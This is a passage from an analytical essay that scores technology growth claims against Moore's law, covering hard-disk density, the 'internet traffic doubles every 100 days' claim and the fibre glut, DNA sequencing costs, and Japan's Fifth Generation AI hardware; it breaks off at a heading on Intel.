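Engineers call this the superparamagnetic limit. They can't avoid it just by using fewer grains for each bit, because the signal then gets noisier. A material with a higher K makes small grains stable, but the head then needs a stronger magnetic field to write to them, and the materials available for heads limit the strength of that field.

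The industry had expected the problem for years. Its first response was perpendicular recording, which orients the magnetization of each bit upright instead of along the track. This allows stronger writing fields, and it kept storage density rising through the late 2000s. By 2012 engineers expected the technique to reach its limit at about one terabit per square inch, and it more or less did.

Based on the density of Toshiba's disk, a 2.5-inch disk would need about 27 terabits per square inch to hold 20 TB. Kryder and Kim's forecast therefore depended on a new recording method, but even the leading candidate had a theoretical limit of 5 to 10 terabits per square inch, according to HotHardware.

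### Heat-assisted recording

That candidate was heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR. Every magnetic material has a Curie temperature, above which it is only weakly magnetic. A HAMR head heats a tiny spot with a laser so that an ordinary magnetic field can set the spot's magnetic direction. The spot then cools and becomes hard to reverse again. The heating and cooling typically take less than a nanosecond. Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the basic idea in 1954, and Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s.

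A 2009 Seagate roadmap showed HAMR taking over in 2010 and being replaced by another technology around 2015, according to Rosenthal's *After A Decade, HAMR Is Still Nearly Here* (DSHR's Blog, 2020). Seagate demonstrated a terabit per square inch in the laboratory in 2012. It later aimed for a HAMR drive of more than 20 TB in 2020, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves*. HAMR drives began shipping in quantity only in early 2025, about 15 years later than the 2009 roadmap had projected. By July 2026 they made up about 40% of Seagate's data-center shipments, the Chinese news site 华商网 reported in *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, plans volume shipments for the first half of 2027.

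Meanwhile, manufacturers increased drives' capacity by putting more disks in them. They filled the cases with helium instead of air, which let them fit more and slightly larger disks. Capacity rose from 3 TB in 2012 to 44 TB in 2026, or 21% a year, about twice as fast as density. Someone who tracked only capacity would have missed much of the slowdown. But a drive can hold only a limited number of disks, so this was largely a one-time gain.

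Prices kept falling after density stalled. Rosenthal noted on DSHR's Blog in 2020 that for about four years none of the savings had come from smaller bits. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the fall in cost per terabyte at 13% a year from 2012 to 2025, the same rate that Ziegler and Trancik found for lithium-ion cells. Since then AI companies' demand for storage has pushed prices up. Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28% in the year to autumn 2026, according to *西部数据电话会*, Bao's (鲍) report on the company's October earnings call.

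HAMR may yet bring faster growth back. The densest product stored about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024 (Lauhoff 2025) and 2,130 in 2025, an 18% rise. Rosenthal thinks a significant acceleration is possible but warns that Seagate may take longer than it projects. The schedule for 50 TB drives supports his caution. In 2023 the Computer History Museum listed them for 2026, but Seagate now plans to start customer tests in 2027 and ship them in 2028. Going from 44 TB to 50 TB in two years would be growth of about 7% a year.

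### Scoring Kryder's law

Kryder's law passes the first test if Moore's law is taken as 41% a year, because density had grown 60% a year for 15 years when Scientific American named the law. The 13-month version fails because density never doubled every 13 months over a period that long. Kryder and Kim's assumption of 40% a year also passes. It matched the growth of the preceding years and the average since 1956, and density was still growing when they wrote. The triple product in fusion, by contrast, had stopped growing before anyone compared it with Moore's law in print.

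Both claims fail on duration. Growth of 60% a year had to last until 2020 to continue for as long as it already had, but even the slower growth after 2005 ended around 2010. Kryder and Kim's forecast required 40% a year for only eleven more years. Growth had averaged about that for more than fifty years, but it continued at that rate for only one or two more.

Most of the predicted outcomes also failed to occur. The $40 drive fell short by a factor of 20 in capacity and 19 in price per terabyte, and consumers never owned 10 to 20 disk drives each. Disks remained cheaper than flash for bulk storage, as Kryder and Kim expected, but their large initial price advantage was enough to ensure that, and it shrank from tenfold in 2009 to about fourfold by 2025.

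## Optical fibre and internet traffic: the claim of doubling every 100 days

In April 1998 the US government reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold each year. This became the best-known growth figure of the internet boom, but it was already out of date before most people heard it. Traffic was doubling about once a year, which was still much faster than Moore's law. Over four years, traffic that doubles annually grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. Companies that believed the false rate helped to lay far more optical fibre than anyone could use.

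### From one company to the US government

The figure came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that connect local ones. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traced the figure's first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

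The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) gives the figure twice. Chapter 2 credits it to UUNET, with an endnote to Inktomi's paper, but the introduction states it as fact: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." The Associated Press opened its story with the claim and attributed it to the government. A month later, the newspaper columnist Curt noted in *Every 100 Days* (1998) that this was the line people remembered from the report.

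The claim soon reached investors. Odlyzko recounts in *Internet growth* that James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited a doubling every three or four months to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the US supply of fiber could not meet demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department's and the FCC's reports, so repetition had made the figure look better supported than it was.

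### Measuring the traffic

Coffman and Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratory, tried to work out the real growth rate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). Carriers didn't publish their traffic, so the two estimated the US total for the end of 1997 in several ways and checked whether the estimates agreed.

The first estimate of internet traffic started with home users. About 20 million accounts, each online 25 hours a month and downloading 5,000 bits a second, would produce about 1,000 terabytes (TB) a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000 TB. The second estimate started with the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, which carried about 1,200 TB a month. This estimate relied on guesses that half of all traffic never left its own network and that 40% of the rest crossed private connections. The exchange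 points would then carry 30% of the total, so the total would be 4,000 TB. The third estimate used the carrier MCI, which reported 170 TB a week and had a market share of 20% to 30%. That implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700 TB a month.

The National Science Foundation ran the main US backbone until the mid-1990s and measured its traffic closely, which gives a good baseline for the earlier years. The table combines those measurements with estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) and a figure for 2001 from *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* (Odlyzko).

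| December of | US backbone traffic (TB a month) | Growth a year since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 101% | 12 months |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 860% | 3.7 months |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 93–116% | 11–13 months |

A doubling time of 3.7 months is about 112 days, so UUNET's figure was nearly right for 1995 and 1996. In those years, web browsers and home accounts brought in millions of new users, and pictures began to replace plain text. Inktomi's paper used no data after 1996. The claim had been false for over a year when the Commerce Department published it.

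These are rough estimates, and Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for anything from 70% to 150% a year, but the estimates are consistent with data from networks that kept good records. In a November 1997 email preserved on a Columbia University page, Vint Cerf, then at MCI, wrote that MCI's backbone traffic was growing 100% a year, down from 500% the year before. Traffic at Telstra, Australia's largest carrier, doubled almost exactly every year from 1997 to 2000. Traffic on the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew 88% a year for nearly five years. The consulting firm RHK estimated faster growth, about 200% a year. Even 70% a year is faster than Moore's law, whether the law means doubling every two years or every 18 months.

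Anyone could have tested the popular version with simple arithmetic. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have reached about 250 million TB a month. Shared among 150 million American users, that is a continuous 5 million bits a second each. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. Rapid growth had failed to last before. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, and Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that the country would have had 200 billion of them by 2000 if this had continued.

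### Traffic and capacity

WorldCom officials later told Dreazen that the 100-day figure had described the capacity of UUNET's network, not its traffic. The growth in capacity partly supports this. Coffman and Odlyzko counted the equivalent of fewer than 50 high-speed lines in UUNET's backbone in mid-1996 and about 400 at the end of 1997, so capacity was growing at least fourfold a year. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko recalls that O'Dell was claiming in May 2000 that capacity doubled every four months. By the end of that year O'Dell was writing that capacity grew eightfold a year and traffic only twofold. But in September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer had told the Washington Post that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

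Capacity is what a company builds and traffic is what customers want carried, so the two matter differently to an investor. Many people in the industry thought the distinction didn't matter because they expected traffic to fill whatever capacity anyone built. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an influential Wall Street analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always gets filled.

JANET, the British university network, accidentally tested the idea that traffic grows to fill new capacity when it doubled its link to the United States on May 28, 1998. Its press release reported brisk use of the new line, with afternoon peaks of nearly 90% of capacity. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third, while weekday use had fallen from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. SWITCH tripled a badly congested link that December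 and saw only a brief spurt in traffic. More capacity did bring more traffic, but not nearly enough to fill the upgraded links.

### Gilder's law and Butters' law

Other claims from the period were about the technology. In a 1994 Forbes ASAP article, listed in Elon University's archive of predictions, the technology writer George Gilder argued that bandwidth was growing far faster than computing power, so the network would take over much of the work of the computer's processor. This idea became known as Gilder's law, but it has no agreed rate, which makes it hard to test. A 2005 Forbes column, quoted in Platformonomics' *The Gilder Fallacy* (2005), gave one, with communications doubling every nine months, storage every 12 and computing power every 18.

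The nine-month figure is also known as Butters' law, after Gerald Butters, who ran optical networking at the equipment maker Lucent. Doubling every nine months is growth of about 150% a year. The Dutch trade magazine Computable explains the law by the way fibre carries data. A fibre can carry many wavelengths (colours) of light at once, each with its own stream of data, so its capacity is the number of wavelengths multiplied by the data rate of each, and engineers were raising both. In 1998 Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm, sent 100 wavelengths at 10 gigabits a second each over 400 km, for a total of one terabit a second, according to *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*.

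In November 1999 Bell Labs sent 160 gigabits a second on a single wavelength. Computable multiplied that by 100 wavelengths to get 16 terabits a second. This would have meant that fibre capacity was doubling about every five months, but the figure combines the best results of two different experiments.

Butters' law described its time fairly well. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that better equipment raised the capacity of a fiber about 100-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, which is a doubling every seven months. But this growth could not last long. Two Bell Labs researchers, Mitra and Stark, calculated that a fiber can carry about 3 bits a second for each hertz of bandwidth. The usable wavelengths span roughly 50 trillion hertz, so the limit is about 150 terabits a second (Light Reading's *Physicists Find Fiber's Limit*). If capacity started at one terabit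 a second in 1998 and doubled every nine months, it would reach that limit in 2003. If the limit were ten times higher, capacity would reach it only two and a half years later.

Traffic growth has slowed as well. VoxEU quotes an estimate by the network company Cisco of 24% a year for 2016 to 2021, well below the pace of Moore's law. VoxEU presents this as a success for Gilder's law and says the amount of data would double three times in those five years. That would be an eightfold increase, whereas growth of 24% a year would only triple the amount.

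### Five hundred times the capacity

A small part of the network was growing quickly, and builders planned as if all of it were. Odlyzko's breakdown of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 makes it possible to work out what demand should have been four years later, with the whole network in 1997 set to 1:

| Network | Share in 1997 | Growth a year | Size in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 0.10 | 100% | 1.6 |
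| Private and other data lines | 0.45 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Voice | 0.45 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |

Odlyzko estimated that demand grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of fiber fivefold. This and the 100-fold improvement in what each fiber could carry raised potential capacity about 500-fold.

If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, the same calculation shows that it would have grown 25,000-fold. Because it started as a tenth of the network's traffic, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold. A 500-fold increase in capacity would have met only a fifth of that demand. Anyone who trusted the 100-day figure would have expected a shortage, as Crowe did.

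The false rate also led companies to misjudge their own performance. In a 2010 summary of network engineers' recollections, Odlyzko describes a meeting with AT&T's internet division at the end of 2000. Managers there had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so they thought they were losing more than half their market share every year, when their share was doubling. Odlyzko expected them to be pleased, but many seemed disappointed, because a shrinking share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

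By June 2001, companies had laid 100 million miles of fiber in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active (Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*). Dreazen reports that 2.7% of fiber in the United States was active in 2002, and that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Most long-distance data carriers went bankrupt. Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, estimated the excess spending between 1997 and 2002 at $70 billion or more, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*.

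Coffman and Odlyzko found that internet traffic kept doubling yearly through 2000, and they blame the crash on investors realizing that the claimed higher rate had been a fantasy. Other factors contributed too. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) lists easy money and deregulation alongside ambitious forecasts, and reports that many builders ran out of cash before they could build the last stretch to their customers. Cleland (2002), in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, testified to Congress that government competition policy had discouraged profit and investment. WorldCom also had more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

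Some people doubted that there was a glut. Analysts quoted in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) thought most routes between major cities were filling up, and blamed the companies' fall on carriers that had pursued growth at any cost. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports that equipment makers were predicting a shortage as late as May 2002, though they had a financial interest in that prediction because they sold fiber.

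Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that blaming WorldCom was like blaming the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters, since nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. He seems right about responsibility, but a dozen companies building the same routes would have looked reckless much sooner if investors had expected demand to grow only fourfold in four years. Butters' law held, which made things worse, because each improvement in equipment multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground and pushed down the prices companies could charge just after they had paid to lay more.

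### Scoring the claims

The 100-day claim fails all three tests. Traffic was not doubling that fast when the Commerce Department published the claim. The supporting data covered 1995 and 1996, so the claim depended on that rate lasting through 1998, but it ended in 1997. The claim also implied a shortage of fibre, but there turned out to be a glut.

The weaker claim, that internet traffic was growing faster than Moore's law, probably passes, although it is no longer true. It was true in 1998, with a record going back to 1990, so it had to hold until about 2006. Traffic was still doubling yearly in 2001, and most growth estimates from later in the decade were above 50% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko also used annual doubling to forecast that data would overtake voice on US long-distance networks around 2002. Voice traffic was 53,000 TB a month at the end of 2000 and growing slowly, and internet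 traffic had reached 40,000 to 70,000 TB a month by the end of 2001, so their forecast was about right.

Butters' law was true of fiber capacity when Lucent promoted it. The version Forbes published in 2005, after about ten years of growth, fails because the growth could not last. By 2015, a single fiber would have had to carry tens of thousands of times the Bell Labs limit. Gilder predicted that the network would take over from the processor but set no date, so his prediction can't be scored.

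## DNA sequencing: a claim that was true for several years

The claim that DNA sequencing was outpacing Moore's law rests on cost reports that a US government agency collected, usually every three months, for two decades, whereas the 100-day figure for internet traffic came from a single company. Sequencing means working out the order of the bases, the four kinds of chemical unit that make up DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. From late 2007 to early 2012, the cost of sequencing a human genome halved about every five months. Over the next ten years, it fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

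### What the cost of a genome includes

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) funded several large sequencing centers and tracked their spending from 2001 to 2022. According to NHGRI, its cost figure includes labor, chemicals, overhead, initial data processing and the sequencing machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. It excludes quality control, project management, the development of new methods, and nearly all later work on the data, including working out what a person's DNA means for their health.

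The figure is also a calculation. NHGRI took the average cost of sequencing a million bases of any DNA and multiplied it by 3,000 for a human-sized genome, then by the coverage, the average number of times a machine must read each base to give a reliable result. In October 2007 a million bases cost $397 and the coverage was 6, which gives $7.1 million. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centers were mostly sequencing other species at the time, and that most of their work was not on human DNA until 2009. Real projects could cost more than the calculation implies. The dog genome, published in 2005 and about as large as a human one, cost about $30 million over the life of the project, while NHGRI's figure for October 2005 was $13.8 million.

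### Three periods

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* lists the cost of sequencing for every reporting period. The table divides this series at the two points where the rate changed most. The last column expresses the fall in cost as growth in the amount of sequencing a dollar buys.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time | Growth a year |
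|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2001–Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 19.5 months | 53% |
| Oct 2007–Jan 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 5.2 months | 400% |
| Jan 2012–May 2022 | $7,666 | $525 | 32 months | 30% |
| Whole record | $95.3 million | $525 | 14.2 months | 80% |
| Moore's law | – | – | 24 months | 41% |

Sequencing was already slightly ahead of Moore's law before 2008, though not if the law means doubling every 18 months.

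The 32-month halving time for the last period makes the decline look faster than it usually was, because over 40% of the progress came in a single quarter. Between April and July 2015, the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363. Without that quarter, the halving time for the period would be about four and a half years. From October 2015 to the end of the record, the halving time was more than five years, so the cost fell more slowly than battery prices have over the long run.

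### Reading millions of fragments at once

Until 2007 the centers used Sanger sequencing, which also produced the first human genome. A chemical reaction makes many partial copies of a DNA fragment that end at different bases. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin tube and reads the last base of each to get the fragment's sequence. Each tube handles one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time, so sequencing more DNA takes more tubes and machines.

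Massively parallel sequencing, also called second-generation sequencing, fixes millions of DNA fragments to a surface. In the version that came to dominate, from the US company Illumina, each round of chemicals adds one base to a matching strand on every fragment, and a camera records which base each strand gained. A single round therefore reads one base from every fragment.

The fragments are much shorter, at 75 to 150 bases, and harder to put in order. NHGRI raised the required coverage from 6 to 30 to compensate. As a result, the cost per genome fell only 930-fold between October 2007 and January 2012, while the cost per base fell about 4,700-fold. The later prices are also for a different product. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment," because a laboratory matches short fragments to an existing human genome instead of assembling a new one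 from scratch.

Switching away from Sanger sequencing was a gain each center could make only once. The cost fell 21-fold in the first year after October 2007, which accounts for nearly half of the halvings in the fast period. NHGRI's accounting makes the switch look more sudden than it was, because the new machines were available from about 2006 but did not enter the cost series until January 2008. The switch explains only part of the decline, since the cost still halved every seven months from October 2008 to January 2012, as manufacturers improved machines that were new and far from their limits. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand also credit the centers for working at a larger scale, preparing samples better and using chemicals more sparingly.

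The drop in 2015 came from a set of Illumina machines called the HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the chemistry hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Illumina had few rivals left by then (NHGRI had stopped tracking the other two second-generation systems in 2013), and a sequencing center's costs depend partly on its supplier's prices. Weak competition may therefore be one reason costs fell so slowly afterwards.

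The gain from the switch still held in 2022, when a genome cost $525. It would have cost about $14,000 if the cost had kept halving every 19.5 months after 2007.

### Targets and forecasts

The most ambitious target came before the fast period. *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* (2004) reported that in February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, invited proposals for technology that would cut the cost of a mammalian genome 10,000-fold in ten years, to $1,000. That meant halving the cost every nine months, about twice as fast as it had been falling. NHGRI (2004) announced the first grants that October, with a nearer goal of $100,000. The cost fell below that level between July and October 2009.

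The cost came close to the larger target, falling 7,200-fold to $4,008 between January 2004 and January 2014. The decline then slowed, so the remaining factor of four took another five years, and the cost first dropped below $1,000 in February 2019. In this case, the funders of research into new methods forecast the next decade much better than an extrapolation of the existing trend would have.

NHGRI made its comparison with Moore's law after the fast period had begun, describing a "sudden and profound out-pacing of Moore's Law beginning in January 2008" on its sequencing costs page. That description of the past is accurate, but other people projected the fast rate forward. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, found that the world's output of sequence data had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade. They projected growth to 2025 at that rate and at slower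 doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and estimated that between 100 million and 2 billion people could have their genomes sequenced by then.

The seven-month rate was already out of date. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report on the main public archives of sequence data, gave a doubling time of 20.6 months for their raw data in October 2015. The archives hold only a small part of all sequence data, but the total output of NHGRI's centers had also been doubling only about every 19 months since January 2012.

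The estimate for 2025 is difficult to check directly because a worldwide count of sequenced genomes is hard to find. However, Stephens and colleagues wrote that the cost per genome would have to fall at least another 10- to 100-fold from $1,000 to sequence hundreds of millions of people. By 2022 it had fallen only by about half, to $525, and at that price 100 million genomes would cost more than $50 billion.

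Even later, *Healthcare System Priorities for Successful Integration of Genomics* (2019) repeated the old rate, describing the cost as halving every five months. If the cost had halved that fast since January 2012, a genome would have cost about six cents by early 2019.

### A $60 genome and a $599 genome

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will replace it with another single curve, because laboratories now choose among machines that produce different kinds of data. Newer "long-read" machines cost more per genome but can read stretches of DNA that machines reading short fragments miss. Figures for later years come mainly from company announcements, which measure different things.

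In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced a "$60 genome". The University of Minnesota Genomics Center says this is the cost of the raw sequencing chemicals (reagents) at 30-fold coverage. It doesn't include the machine or the staff. Illumina claimed a $200 genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling "clinical-grade" genomes to the public at a list price of $599. NHGRI warns in a fact sheet that a price can be higher or lower than the cost, and that companies often don't reveal what their figures include.

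| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $525 | May 2022 | NHGRI's production cost, with labor, machines and overhead |
| $200 | 2024 | Illumina's claim for its own machines |
| $60 | October 2026 | Reagents only, on Ultima's machine |
| $599 | August 2026 | List price to a consumer |

Ultima's own figures don't support the claim that sequencing is beating Moore's law again, although a chart combining the $525 and the $60 would show the cost halving every 17 months since 2022. Ultima's commercial chief told The Scientist, in *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*, that the company had talked about a $100 genome when it came to market a little over two years earlier, and had since reached $80. The fall from $100 to $60 took more than two years, so the cost was halving more slowly than once every 2.7 years.

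All of these production figures leave out costs that don't fall as quickly. *Bioinformatics Workflow for Clinical Whole Genome Sequencing at Partners HealthCare Personalized Medicine* describes a clinical laboratory that spent about $245 to process one genome's data and store it for a year, with more than half going to staff time. The $245 doesn't include the cost of specialists to interpret the results.

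### What patients got

When NHGRI announced a later round of grants, it described its vision of a $1,000 genome that would make sequencing "part of routine medical care" and let doctors tailor treatment to each patient. In 2013, *Data compression for sequencing data* still predicted that the next generation of machines would rapidly bring closer the day when personalized medicine is "available to the masses".

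By April 2014, Illumina was advertising a $1,000 genome. That month Dark Daily (2014), a news service for clinical laboratories, reported an expert's objection that few patients could get one because interpretation cost so much. Analyzing the exome, the roughly 1% of the genome that codes for proteins, cost between $3,000 and $13,000. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand acknowledge that most of the health benefits of the first human genome took years to begin. Studies have since linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to human traits and diseases, but scientists understand few of them well.

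The early promises had not stressed some of the benefits. The American Society of Human Genetics (2020) pointed to sequencing's role in tracking the virus that causes COVID-19 and in developing vaccines quickly. By 2026 hospitals also used short-read sequencing for prenatal tests on the mother's blood and to detect traces of cancer left after treatment. Omics! Omics!'s *ASHG Notebook* (2026) reports that a leading rare-disease group at Radboud University in the Netherlands sequences about 5,000 genomes a year and hopes to reach 25,000 within three years. This is routine care for people with suspected genetic disorders, still far from sequencing everyone. At 5,000 genomes a year each, 2,000 such groups would need ten years to reach the lower estimate of 100 million people.

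### How the start date changes the answer

Over the whole record, sequencing costs fell faster than Moore's law. According to NHGRI's comparison, a genome would have cost $78,229 in May 2022 if the cost had followed Moore's law from September 2001. That is 149 times the actual cost. But the ratio was about 600 in October 2015, so sequencing lost three-quarters of its lead in less than seven years.

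Every row below ends in May 2022, and only the starting point differs.

| Starting from | Cost then | Halving time to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | 14.2 months |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 12.7 months |
| January 2010 | $46,774 | 22.9 months |
| October 2010 | $29,092 | 24.0 months |
| January 2011 | $20,963 | 25.6 months |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | 32 months |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 63 months |

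The average rate of improvement beats Moore's law if the period starts before a break-even point in 2010, but generally doesn't if it starts in 2011 or later. For start dates near that point, the end date matters too, because the quarterly figures fluctuate. From January 2011 to November 2020 the halving time was 22 months, but adding one more quarter lengthens it to 26 months.

The long-run average is suitable for measuring how much cheaper sequencing became, but it was a poor guide for anyone planning ahead in January 2012. From September 2001 to January 2012, the cost halved every nine months on average. Over the next ten years and four months, it halved every 32 months on average.

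### Scoring the claims

NHGRI's claim passes the first test, since sequencing costs were falling several times faster than Moore's law. The newest research NHGRI cites alongside the claim is from 2011, about three years into the fast period, so the lead over Moore's law had to last until about 2014. It did, with the cost halving every 15 months from January 2011 to January 2014.

The specific fast rates did not last. By January 2012, the cost of sequencing had been halving every five months for about four years, but that rate ended almost immediately afterward. Stephens and colleagues projected that the amount of sequencing data would double every seven months until 2025, but that rate had ended before they published the projection.

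The cost of sequencing a genome fell to $100,000 on time but reached $1,000 about five years late. Sequencing has become routine for some patients, mainly those with rare diseases, cancer or a pregnancy to screen, but the $1,000 genome has not brought personalized medicine to most people.

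## AI hardware: from Japan's Fifth Generation project to Nvidia's chips

The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest while laboratories were making a one-time switch, and AI chips have gained much of their speed from similar one-time changes. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports a 1,000-fold improvement in ten years, which is a doubling every year. Most of this came from representing numbers with fewer bits and redesigning the chips' instructions. With the number of bits held fixed, chips have improved at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

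Two older claims predicted that special-purpose machines would overtake ordinary computers. Such machines compete with Moore's law, because ordinary processors keep improving while engineers design the special ones. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a design that starts S times faster keeps its lead for 2 × log₂ S years. A twofold advantage lasts two years, and a 100-fold advantage lasts about 13.

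### Logical inferences per second

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project and used logic programming languages such as Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts, such as who is whose parent, and rules, such as one defining a grandparent as a parent's parent. To find someone's grandparents, the computer applies the rule and looks up the facts it needs. Each step is a logical inference, and engineers rated machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

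LIPS (logical inferences per second) is an unreliable measure because some inferences take much more work than others. According to *1983–1993*, a history of Prolog systems (Van Roy, 1993), published figures conventionally came from one small program, which reverses a list of 30 items in 496 inferences. A 1977 DEC-10 mainframe ran it in 53.7 milliseconds, or about 9,200 LIPS.

An official summary by Koichi Furukawa, excerpted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), gives the project's target as a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. Even the lower figure is about 11,000 times the speed of the DEC-10, a 1977 mainframe, whereas Moore's law gives 32-fold growth in a decade. But up to 1,000-fold of that increase could come from using a thousand processors. Each would then need to be only about 11 times as fast as the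 DEC-10, so the lower target didn't require individual processors to beat Moore's law.

ICOT reached the lower target by 1992. Stickel's *Report on ICOT* (1992) and Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, both by outside evaluators, put the speed at about 100 million LIPS, though Tärnlund cautioned that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". Feigenbaum, another evaluator, gave 150 million. A project document, *What is PIM?*, claims about 250 million for a 512-processor machine, but that figure is roughly 512 times the speed of one processor on a simple list-joining task, so it assumes that every processor stays busy. The project cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

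Furukawa also reported that the speed of a single processor had quadrupled every three years, or grown 59% a year. Van Roy's figures for ICOT's workstations support this rate only for the first three years. The second model, in December 1986, was three to four times as fast as the first, in December 1983. The third took four more years and was only two to three times as fast as the second. Over the whole seven years, speed doubled every 2.0 to 2.7 years, no better than Moore's law. A good part of the first jump came from software, since a new way of running Prolog doubled the speed of the original machine.

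### Why ordinary processors won

By the early 1990s, the fastest Prolog system in Van Roy's comparison ran on a general-purpose processor. The speeds below are relative to the DEC-10 and averaged over five small test programs. Van Roy warns that they show trends and don't apply to large programs.

| System | Processor | Speed (DEC-10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-II, ICOT's second workstation (1986) | Built for Prolog | 16 |
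| KCM, a European machine (1989) | Built for Prolog | 32 |
| Aquarius on the VLSI-BAM chip (1991) | Built for Prolog | 72 |
| SICStus on a Sun SPARCstation 1+ | General-purpose | 17 |
| Aquarius on a DECstation 5000 | General-purpose | 71 |
| Parma on a MIPS R3230 | General-purpose | 140 |

The two Aquarius rows are the most useful comparison because they use closely related software. The Berkeley researchers who designed the VLSI-BAM found that its special features made Prolog run 1.7 times as fast while taking up only about a tenth of the chip. But a 1.7-fold speedup equals only a year and a half of Moore's law, and the chip took about three years to design and build. Its clock was also slower than the DECstation's, which cancelled out the speedup.

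Better compilers, which translate Prolog into machine instructions, helped ordinary processors too. The Aquarius and Parma compilers analyzed a program in advance to find checks the machine could skip, which removed much of the work that special hardware was supposed to speed up. From 1977 to the early 1990s, the best Prolog speed rose 140-fold, doubling about every two years.

Stickel explains that a special-purpose processor can beat a general-purpose one of the same age, but its maker has to recover the development cost from far fewer customers. Sales of mass-market processors pay for improvements that eventually make them competitive even at tasks they don't suit. The market for Prolog machines was tiny. Mitsubishi and Oki shipped more than 500 of ICOT's second workstation, mostly to ICOT itself, and only about 50 KCMs went to the laboratory that designed them and its member companies.

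Lisp machines had the same problem. American companies built these workstations to run Lisp, then the main language of AI research in the United States. Stickel noted in 1992 that little interest remained in special processors for Lisp or Prolog. Van Roy also compares the decline of Prolog hardware to the history of Lisp machines, and in a 1995 note he attributed the decline to rapid improvements in both compilers and standard hardware.

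After the main project ended, ICOT inadvertently tested how much its special hardware helped. Its researchers wrote a portable version of their programming language for ordinary Unix computers, then tried it on one of their own parallel machines. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) reports that it ran about as fast as the original version, which used the machine's special features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original, which also had the overhead of supporting several processors and used pointers twice as long. Still, ICOT had found that its special hardware made little difference, and it moved its main software to Unix machines.

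The project had also forecast that by 2000 a single circuit board would be 100 times as fast as one from its latest machine, a doubling about every 14 months. ICOT's follow-on work was on software instead, so it never tested that forecast. According to Feigenbaum's evaluation, the project's applications were only demonstrations, and the lack of useful ones and the reliance on an unusual language had disenchanted Japan's computer makers.

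### Intel's 100-fold promise

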